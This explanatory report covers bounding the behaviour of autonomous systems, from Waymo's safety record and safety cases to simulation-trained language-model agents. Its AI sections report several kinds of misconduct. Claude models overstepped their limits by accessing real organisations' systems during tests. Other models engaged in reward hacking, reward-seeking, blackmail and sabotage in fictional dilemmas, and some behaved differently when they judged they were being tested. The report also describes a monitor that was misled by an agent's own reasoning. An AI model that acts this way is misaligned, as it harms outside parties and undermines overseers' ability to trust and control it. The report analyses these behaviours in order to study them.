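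The overall reduction also depends on the kind of traffic. Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In a city where rear-end crashes make up a larger share, the overall reduction would probably be smaller, even if the software performed the same. The five cities also have little snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

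### Closed lanes and stopped school buses

Some of Waymo's vehicles had trouble on freeways in 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's vehicle regulator said that three of them had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes similar incidents in which robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs.

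California's regulator called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Days later, in November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles and that some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury related to the closed lanes, and that it was still developing a remedy.

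Roadworks are a foreseeable hazard, but a closed lane changes which parts of a familiar road a vehicle may use, sometimes from one night to the next. The incidents do not contradict the crash record, which covers surface streets, but they show that a record from one kind of road is weak evidence about another.

In a second case, Waymo's vehicles in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly broke a traffic rule by driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. Waymo said that it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, the American road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator did so because most of the reported incidents happened after that date.

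The correction did not stop the violations. More incidents occurred after it than before, but this does not prove that it had no effect, because the later period may have been longer and the fleet larger. "Never pass a stopped school bus" is a bound in the strict sense, and the vehicles broke it in two cities where they had no serious crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from these incidents in its recall filing. A system can therefore have an excellent crash record while repeatedly exceeding one of its limits, so evidence about a limit requires counting violations of that limit.

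### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo's figures combine all its software versions, so they are averages over several systems. The company explains that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each comparison. Suppose a new version drives 4 million miles a week for four weeks. If it has serious crashes at the average rate in Waymo's record, the chance of having none in that time is about 84%. If the update has doubled that rate, the chance is still about 70%. Four weeks without a serious crash would therefore be weak evidence that the update had not doubled the rate.

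Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if a developer changes even a single line of the planning software, the test must start again, because the change may have introduced a new failure. The stopping rule in ISO 21448 leads to a similar difficulty, since a serious failure forces developers to change the system they were testing. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019 that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete.

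Ignoring the old version's record is usually too pessimistic, because developers often have good reasons to believe that a new version is no worse. Conservative Bayesian inference can show how much those reasons should count. In the next example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The assessors now want to make the same claim about the new version.

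| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice the distance that the old version originally needed. This is because the assessors were 90% confident that the old version met a very demanding goal, but they believe only that the new version is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged vehicle to another city and believes that the roads there are no more dangerous.

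More miles with the old version do not always reduce the distance the new version must drive. If the old version's record becomes extremely long, the worst case in the calculation becomes one in which the old version was exceptionally safe. It is then harder to support the belief that the new version is at least as good, and the required distance rises again.

A separate safety mechanism can keep more of the operating record relevant after an update. If a simple, verified monitor prevents most accidents, changing the learned policy may have little effect on the accident rate. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a possible reason to treat the rate as constant through a series of updates, but only as a first approximation, because a new policy can put the monitor in situations that the old record does not cover.

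## Language-model agents trained and tested in simulated environments

Developers train and test software agents in much the same way as the warehouse robot. Most of these agents run on a *language model*, a neural network that predicts text. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result returns to the model as more text. Suppose a company uses such an agent to tidy its customer database but forbids it to delete any record without a manager's approval. The developers have watched it obey this rule in thousands of runs on a mock database. Those runs do not prove that it will obey the rule on the real database, for the same reasons as with the robot. A new difficulty is that the agent may be able to work out which database it is using.

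### Artificial workplaces

The simulator for a software agent is usually called an *environment*. It consists of a task, a set of tools and a grader that turns the outcome into a reward. A coding environment might contain a codebase with a bug, and its grader might run automated tests. An office environment might contain mock websites, an inbox and simulated colleagues whose messages come from a second language model.

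Agents in these environments learn by reinforcement learning, producing text instead of motor commands. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes a small training run of 100 steps, each with 32 tasks and 16 attempts per task, for a total of 51,200 attempts. The algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that task. If 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts, which scored 0.75 above the average, more likely and the others, which scored 0.25 below it, less likely.

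This calculation uses only the reward, so an agent that passes by deleting the failing test gains as much as one that repairs the code, unless the grader detects the deletion. This is *reward hacking*, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as taking actions that the designers did not intend but that lead to high reward. The simulated creatures that gained free energy from errors in their physics engine did the same.

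### What takes the place of the sim-to-real gap

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, applies the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulation and the real world, to language models. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor does not respond to it, but hammering a nail depends on forces between hand and hammer that are hard to model. Go has exact rules, so a program that practised against itself could beat human champions. Programming languages also have exact rules, and software can check mathematical proofs. Lee argues that progress in programming and mathematics has been rapid because their sim-to-real gaps are small, and that it is slower in most office work because that work involves other people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate.

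Lee's argument is about skill, but a simulation can closely match deployment in the skills a task requires and still differ greatly in what matters for keeping an agent within its limits. A deletion command works identically on a mock database and a real one, so an agent can master it in simulation. But no customer loses anything when a mock record disappears, and the simulated manager may be a script that always answers within a second. The agent could learn every command perfectly without ever facing a deadline while the manager is on holiday.

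### Agents that can recognise a test

A robot policy can exploit a simulator's errors without representing the simulator, whereas a language model can state in its written reasoning that it is being tested and then act on that conclusion. *Test awareness* here means that a model concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a test or simulation. A robot policy with memory has a related ability to work out which floor it is on.

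If behaviour depends on this conclusion, the failure rate in use is

w · p_sim + (1 − w) · p_real,

where w is the share of real runs in which the agent concludes that it is in a simulation, p_sim is its failure rate when it concludes this, and p_real is its failure rate when it does not. The rate in tests follows the same formula with a different w. Suppose two agents each conclude "simulation" in 95% of test runs and 2% of real runs.

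| | Failure rate after concluding "simulation" | Failure rate otherwise | Rate in tests | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that behaves better in tests | 0.1% | 5% | 0.35% | 4.9% |
| Agent that behaves worse in tests | 30% | 0% | 28.5% | 0.6% |

Testing understates the first agent's failure rate by a factor of 14 and overstates the second's by a factor of almost 50. To correct either figure, the developers need to know how often the agent mistakes real work for a simulation. They cannot measure this in simulated runs, because an agent that concludes it is in a simulation is correct in those runs.

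The earlier upper bound on the real failure rate, the simulated rate plus the total variation distance δ, also applies here. If an agent receives equal numbers of test and real cases and labels 80% of them correctly, δ is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Even if the agent never failed a test, the bound on its real failure rate would be 60% or higher. To bring the bound within one percentage point of the test failure rate, developers would need tests that nobody could distinguish from real work with more than 50.5% accuracy.

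### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models acted against real outside systems.

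In its July report, Anthropic attributed this largely to the models' mistaken belief that the real targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. Since July, the researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the records, sometimes after editing the evidence, and the results differed between models.

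Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When the researchers strengthened that evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated conclusion therefore poorly predicted what would change its behaviour.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns. The rate was still 67% with an added registration record for a business several years old, but fell to 23% with a notice on the system forbidding access and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. A test of only whether this model could tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed the cause of the failure.

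An internal research model concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. It later realised that its target was real and stopped. But when the researchers reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Anyone who had seen only the original run might have thought the model would reliably stop.

Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, it may bias models towards concluding that they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training situations are simulated, and an agent now finds evidence that is 100 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. If the agent treated its training as a guide to how common real systems are, it would still put the chance that the system is real at only about 9%.

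This cannot be the whole explanation for Mythos 5. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic takes the difference as evidence that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Some of the difference may have been reasonable, though, because the fresh copies had not read the instruction that denied internet access.

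The incidents were rare among the tests. The first three comprised six runs, which the company found by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. A random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 96% chance of containing none of the six. As with oil on the warehouse floor, the danger came from a particular combination of conditions. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and also had no permitted solution.

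### What simulated replications can measure

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with that combination. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

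The newer models might hold back whenever they recognise that a system is real, but Mythos 5 also called its environment a simulation during the real incident, wrongly. The replication cannot show how often the newer models would make that mistake, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges. The failure rates are also hard to apply to ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise.

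For a more direct measurement, the researchers stopped the records of the real incidents just before a harmful step and asked various models whether the systems were real. On the two records in which the original model had claimed to be in a simulation, Mythos 5.1 did best, answering correctly about 65% and 79% of the time. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly at most 22% of the time.

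These answers may not match what the models would do. In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. The models were also usually judging records that another model had produced. The percentages are useful for comparing models, but they are not the value of w that the developers of a database agent would need.

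### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers also train models directly to respect limits, as part of *alignment training*, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, examined whether this training transfers to unfamiliar situations. It used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the test, so the model could not have learned about the test from that publication.

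| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model makes the right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

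Training on the larger set of test-like dilemmas and training on the advice conversations gave about the same result on the test, but the model trained on advice did better overall on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on such separate measures. They warn that this kind of training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. A production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a blackmail rate near zero through such training, but it misbehaved much more often than a later model in situations very different from those it was trained on.

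In one experiment, training on documents about the company's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training helped too, even though the model never needed the tools.

These are good results for a training method, but they do not establish a bound. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which a model would take harmful action that their tests do not detect. Behaviour can also depend on seemingly irrelevant details. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude.

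Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to predict the effects of training. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them with deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other version, which employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, more varied training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

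Results also vary between models. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. Removing bad examples is also unreliable. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced a tendency to blackmail back to the model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts did not.

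### Varied training and reward-seeking

Domain randomization is used in the hope that a policy will rely on what its varied training conditions share, such as the laws of motion. Training environments for agents also all contain a grader, so an agent can do well in all of them by working out what the grader will reward. Meinke calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. For example, a model might notice that it could cheat on a coding task, reason that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the task honestly. It would pass the test, but it would not have that reason to be honest where it expected no check.

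*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds in the current environment by 1.01. A general strategy that works in every environment starts out 1,000 times rarer than each local habit, which works in only one. If there is only one environment, both grow equally and the general strategy stays 1,000 times rarer. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each local habit is reinforced 100 times and grows 2.7-fold, while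 the general strategy is reinforced all 1,000 times and grows about 21,000-fold. The general strategy ends up nearly eight times as common as each local habit. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can similarly make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

Evidence from real models suggests that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions favored what the grader would reward more than earlier ones did. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on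 an open model and did not find it.

The prediction is compatible with the finding that varied alignment training helps. Variety favours any strategy that succeeds in every environment. "Satisfy the grader" is one such strategy, and "respect the owner's wishes" may be another. Which one spreads depends on whether the rewards distinguish between them. If the grader rewards exactly what the owner wants in every training environment, both strategies earn the same reward, and adding more environments of the same kind cannot favour one over the other. As with the missing ramp, randomizing everything else does not supply the missing case, which here is one without a grader.

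Small changes in reward can also produce large changes in behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) presents a mathematical framework for studying how stable the best policy is when the reward changes. Suppose the database agent earns 1.00 for finishing with approval and 0.99 for finishing without it. The best policy is always to ask for approval. If the developers then subtract 0.02 for the delay that asking causes, the best policy is never to ask, and the rate of violations rises from zero to 100%. Testers therefore cannot assume that a small change in reward will change the agent's behaviour only slightly.

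### Limits enforced outside the model

The company can enforce some bounds without relying on the agent's training. For example, it can remove the permission to delete records from the agent's account and have a separate program delete a record only after the manager approves. Engineers can then list the account's permissions and check them exactly. The bound holds whatever text the model produces, as long as the software enforces the permissions and the agent has no other way to delete a record. A robot's action filter depends on the same kind of condition. The enforcing software is also well suited to formal verification.

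An instruction to the model does not enforce anything. In the 2026 incidents, the prompt included a statement that there was no internet access, but the network allowed connections. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Engineers could have checked the isolation by trying to open an outside connection from inside each environment. Finding the failures afterwards took far more work. The first search missed one incident, and the company later scanned about 481 million records.

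An agent cannot be isolated if its job requires outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Engineers could still check a narrower limit, such as a list of permitted addresses. But a rule such as "do nothing that the owner would object to" depends on facts that no permission system contains. The agent has to apply that rule itself, so the limit depends on the model's dispositions. Nobody can yet prove that an agent will stay within such a limit, because nobody can write the rule as a formula and current verifiers already struggle with some networks thousands of times smaller than a language model.

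A monitor that reads an agent's work can catch some violations, but a monitor that is also a language model has its own dispositions. Anthropic tested one such monitor on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When it was shown only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

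Enforced limits can also depend on the agent's dispositions when a person's decision is part of the mechanism. The company can verify that no record is deleted without the manager's approval, but the manager may approve a deletion because the agent has misdescribed the record.

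## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Permissions can stop a database agent from deleting records, but somebody still has to show that the permissions work and that the manager who approves deletions is well informed. Every method of bounding behaviour relies on some assumption of this kind, which other evidence must support. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that aviation and nuclear power already use them widely.

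### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "in this warehouse, the robot overshoots its 0.6 m limit at most once in 10,000 stops". The argument divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. The evidence may be a proof, a test result, a measurement or an operating record. Assumptions are the statements the argument relies on. A *defeater* is a doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step of the argument. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which developers of autonomous systems address defeaters explicitly.

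The argument for the warehouse robot can start from the braking proof, which rules out an overshoot as long as all its assumptions hold. Every overshoot therefore requires at least one false assumption. Let uᵢ be the chance, at each stop, that assumption i is false and no safeguard responds in time. Then

P(overshoot) ≤ Σ uᵢ,

whether or not the assumptions tend to fail together. The developers need evidence that each uᵢ is small.

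| Assumption of the proof | Evidence for it | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes can deliver 3.92 m/s² | A sensor checks the floor ahead | The sensor misses a clear liquid |
| The brakes respond within 0.02 s | Engineers time the brakes after every update | An update adds 0.05 s of delay |
| The measured distance is at most 5 cm too long | Engineers compare readings with a tape measure | Dark clothing reflects too little light |
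| The obstacle stays still | Locked gates keep people out of the aisles | Somebody props a gate open |

If each of the four chances is at most one in 100,000, the robot overshoots at most once in 25,000 stops, which satisfies the claim.

### How one kind of evidence supports another

Simulation is useful at the start for finding weak points. Developers can run thousands of simulated stops with varied friction, delays and loads, and learn from the failures which quantities matter. For this robot they are friction and delay, so the designers write limits on both into the proof. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this, because the proof doesn't rely on its results.

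The proof covers every floor that allows the assumed deceleration, and the floor sensor acts as the monitor. The robot slows to 1.3 m/s in time unless the sensor confirms a friction coefficient of at least 0.4 ahead. This safeguard works only if the sensor detects the oil and no floor has a coefficient below 0.15.

Staff can test the sensor against field records. Suppose they measure the floor's friction every shift and find 300 slippery patches in a year, all of which the sensor had warned of. Then, with 95% confidence, the sensor misses at most about 1% of such patches. If a survey also shows, with 95% confidence, that at most one stop in 1,000 is on a slippery patch, then at most one stop in 100,000 is on a patch that the sensor missed. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure holds with at least 90% confidence.

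The multiplication is valid because the 1% is the miss rate on slippery floors. The sensor's accuracy over all floors could not replace it, since a sensor that is right 99.9% of the time could still miss every slippery patch. The staff must also look for oil everywhere, because if they check only where the sensor has raised a warning, they will never find a patch it missed.

Salako and Muhammad describe how a vehicle's log could support this kind of check. Each entry would record the monitor's decision, the data behind it, the software version and the driving conditions. Analysts could then select one version's decisions on, say, dry city streets in daylight.

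Pooling results from different conditions can hide a lack of evidence about one of them. Suppose the robot has made 9,990 stops on dry floors and 10 on wet floors, all successfully. The pooled record rules out failure rates above about 0.03%, but the ten wet stops rule out only rates above about 26%. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method for estimating confidence separately for each situation. It combines Bayesian statistics with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Under a standard rule, the uncertainty after n trials is 2/(n + 2), or about 17% for the wet floors and 0.02% for the dry ones, so a reviewer can see where evidence is lacking.

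### When the evidence shares a mistake

Several pieces of evidence can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the simulator, the proof and the monitor all rely on the assumption that the distance sensor reads at most 5 cm too long, but it reads 20 cm too long when a person wears dark clothing. The simulator generates readings with the wrong error limit, so the robot passes its tests. The proof covers errors of only up to 5 cm, and the monitor takes its distances from the same sensor, so none of the three can reveal the mistake.

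An assessor might give each piece of evidence a 5% chance of being misleading and multiply:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. But suppose that two of those five percentage points come from the chance that the shared sensor model is wrong. The chance that all three are misleading is then at least 2%, which is 160 times higher.

More simulation with the same sensor model would leave the 2% unchanged. Measuring real stops with a tape measure would help, because the tape does not depend on the sensor. Suppose the measurements would expose a wrong sensor model 90% of the time, and they find nothing wrong. The chance that the model is wrong then falls to

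(0.02 × 0.1)/(0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%.

A list of hazards can be a shared assumption too. If the same engineers write the simulator, the proof and the monitor, and none of them thinks of ramps, all three will leave ramps out. Evidence from ordinary operation does not depend on the engineers' list, so it is worth including even when it adds few trials.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Safety cases are now part of international vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that the forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further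 checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, has no mutual recognition. The American road-safety regulator NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules into national law. An official of the UN working party behind the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

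UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describe the main duties of a manufacturer:

- It must run a safety management system, open to audit, that covers the driving system's whole life.
- It must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
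- It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its test methods are credible.
- It must monitor the system after release, report serious events and equip each vehicle to record safety data.

The driving requirements are strictly worded. The January 2026 draft, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) quotes in its comments to the American regulator, requires an automated driving system (ADS) to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It also states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" and that the system "shall comply with traffic rules".

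The sentence about collisions is an absolute bound with no stated assumptions. The Alliance, which represents car makers and their suppliers, objects that no vehicle could meet it, because sensors can be obscured, other road users are unpredictable and every car needs some distance to stop. It prefers a standard of no unreasonable risk. The objection is correct if the sentence is read as a claim that must be proved. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety offers a conditional version, with stated assumptions about sensors, brakes and other drivers.

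In practice, the safety case has to supply those conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that, according to the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is sensible because no fixed set of tests could cover every road, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever reviews the safety case.

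### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

The draft rules let simulation count as evidence if the manufacturer documents the simulation's limits. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro, which sells driving simulators, reports that a manufacturer must describe its simulation tools and identify their scope, limitations and assumptions.

For the warehouse robot, such a statement might specify that the simulator covers level floors with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8 and speeds up to 2 m/s, but does not model slopes or worn brakes. It might also include the result that simulated and measured stopping distances differed by at most 2 cm in 200 paired stops. A reviewer could then add 2 cm to the longest simulated stopping distance, 0.51 m, and see that the total, 0.53 m, is still within the limit. The reviewer would also know not to accept a simulated stop on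 a ramp as evidence.

Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the safety case's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, under which these tests could be virtual but should stay within the simulator's scope and capability. This restriction is useful, but tests run on the manufacturer's own simulator will share its errors, so some of the confirming tests need to take place on a track or a road.

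The Alliance complains that the simulation rules are too prescriptive, extending even to the qualifications of individual staff, yet set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second complaint matters more for establishing a bound, because a manufacturer could employ qualified staff and document every limitation without showing that the simulator's error is smaller than the vehicle's safety margin. Regulators have not settled this for other vehicle rules either. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, at a May 2026 workshop on introducing virtual testing more widely, the points that still needed agreement included uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

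### Whether the rules are strict enough

Supporters emphasise that the rules replace differing national ones. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, says in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the uniform requirements will help prevent the fragmentation that has confused developers and caused them extra work. The chairman of the working party behind the proposal told reporters that it was "not a compromise on safety". Parts suppliers also welcomed the rules, but their European association, CLEPA, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data recording would raise costs.

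Critics think the requirements leave too much open. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, from the German motor trade press, calls the demands on driving skill modest. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argued in its comments on the draft that comparing a system with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria. The Alliance makes the same point, so the industry and one of its main critics agree that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver.

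The result could depend on the choice of measure. Waymo's vehicles, for example, would do very well on a comparison of crash rates but badly on the rule about stopped school buses.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about who should judge a safety case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes after release. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases there would become "unreviewed self-attestations" and wants independent experts to check them. The Alliance replies that a review of a company's internal processes depends on the reviewer's judgement, and that using a third party does not make it objective. The Alliance is right that reviewers can disagree, but Consumer Reports has the better argument because an outside reviewer is more likely to notice an assumption that everybody inside the company shares.

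Who reviews the safety case may differ between countries. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary, says that an approval authority reviews it under the 1958 agreement and that a designated assessor may do so under the 1998 one. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report how far their vehicles drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, and whether a vehicle had left its operational design domain before an incident.

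### Releasing a system in stages

Monitoring after release is more useful if the first release is small. Salako and Muhammad summarise *confidence bootstrapping*, a method Bishop and colleagues developed for autonomous vehicles. The developers release the system in stages, starting with small ones, and safe operation in these supports larger ones. Before each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance that the system will operate without failure for a set period.

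A simplified version for the warehouse robot shows how this works. Suppose that the assessors are 90% confident that the robot will never overshoot, and that they make no claim about its failure rate p if it can. After n stops without an overshoot, the chance of at least one in the next m stops is at most the largest value, over all p, of

0.1(1 − p)ⁿ[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ].

| Stops so far without an overshoot | Next 100 stops | Next 1,000 stops | Next 10,000 stops |
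|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The risk at each stage depends on the stage's size relative to the record so far. Developers who accept a 2.6% risk per stage can double the record each time, going from 1,000 stops to more than 10,000 in four stages. If they accept only 0.4%, each stage can add 10% to the record, and they need 25 stages to pass 10,000.

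Staging a release reduces the number of people exposed to a flaw before the developers find it, although a flawed robot is still as likely to fail eventually. A fleet of 100 robots that each overshoot once in 10,000 stops would have about five overshoots in its first shift. A single robot would take 20 shifts on average to overshoot once, and the company could then stop the release.

The method still depends on the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people now want from autonomous vehicles. The method also requires later stages to resemble earlier ones. If a robot makes its first 10,000 stops in level aisles, that record has little relevance to a loading bay with a ramp, so the developers should treat a move there as a new first stage.

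A failure-free record can also be harder to interpret than one with a few failures. Doubts about whether the tests are independent eventually undermine a failure-free record, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence can approach certainty when the record includes some failures. One reason may be that isolated failures among many successes suggest the successes didn't just come from a long spell of easy conditions. Consecutive failures require more testing to offset than the same number spread out.

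### Systems without a describable operating domain

Safety cases may not suit general-purpose AI. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case for a "given operational context", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly refers to deployment "in a given context". The warehouse robot has such a context, because its developers can list its floors, loads and speeds. A general-purpose language model may write software for one user and give medical advice to the next, so its operating domain is roughly whatever people ask of it.

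The boundary of the system is also unclear. A robot ends at its wheels and sensors, but a language-model agent may use other companies' tools, give instructions to other agents and save notes that influence its later behaviour. If developers cannot describe the domain or the boundary, they cannot say which tests are representative or list the assumptions whose failure would lead to harm. The sum Σ uᵢ would then omit the terms for the assumptions they missed.

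A safety case can cover one use of a model instead of the model itself. For example, an agent that tidies a customer database has a domain that can be described, the database itself, and its account's permissions enforce the boundary. A hospital that uses the same model to draft letters would need a separate safety case. Each safety case would rely mainly on the enforced permissions to establish its bound.

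This reply does not help with uses that developers cannot restrict in this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that relies on the model's honesty instead of a list of conditions. Developers would train the model through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The argument makes four claims: that the model has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the model will not become much less honest during use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim rules out any setting where a single error would break a bound. Researchers would also have to solve the open problems that the sketch identifies before the argument could be compelling.

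Defenders also value writing the argument down. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer says that thinking about safety cases drew attention to failures too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. The same article warns that people assigned to argue that a system is safe may reason towards that conclusion. An independent reviewer whose job is to find defeaters would reduce this risk.

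For now, the narrow approach is stronger, but it limits what a company can change without new evidence. If the company wants to give its database agent a web browser and an email account, it needs a new safety case first, because the agent could then reach systems and people that the original case did not cover.
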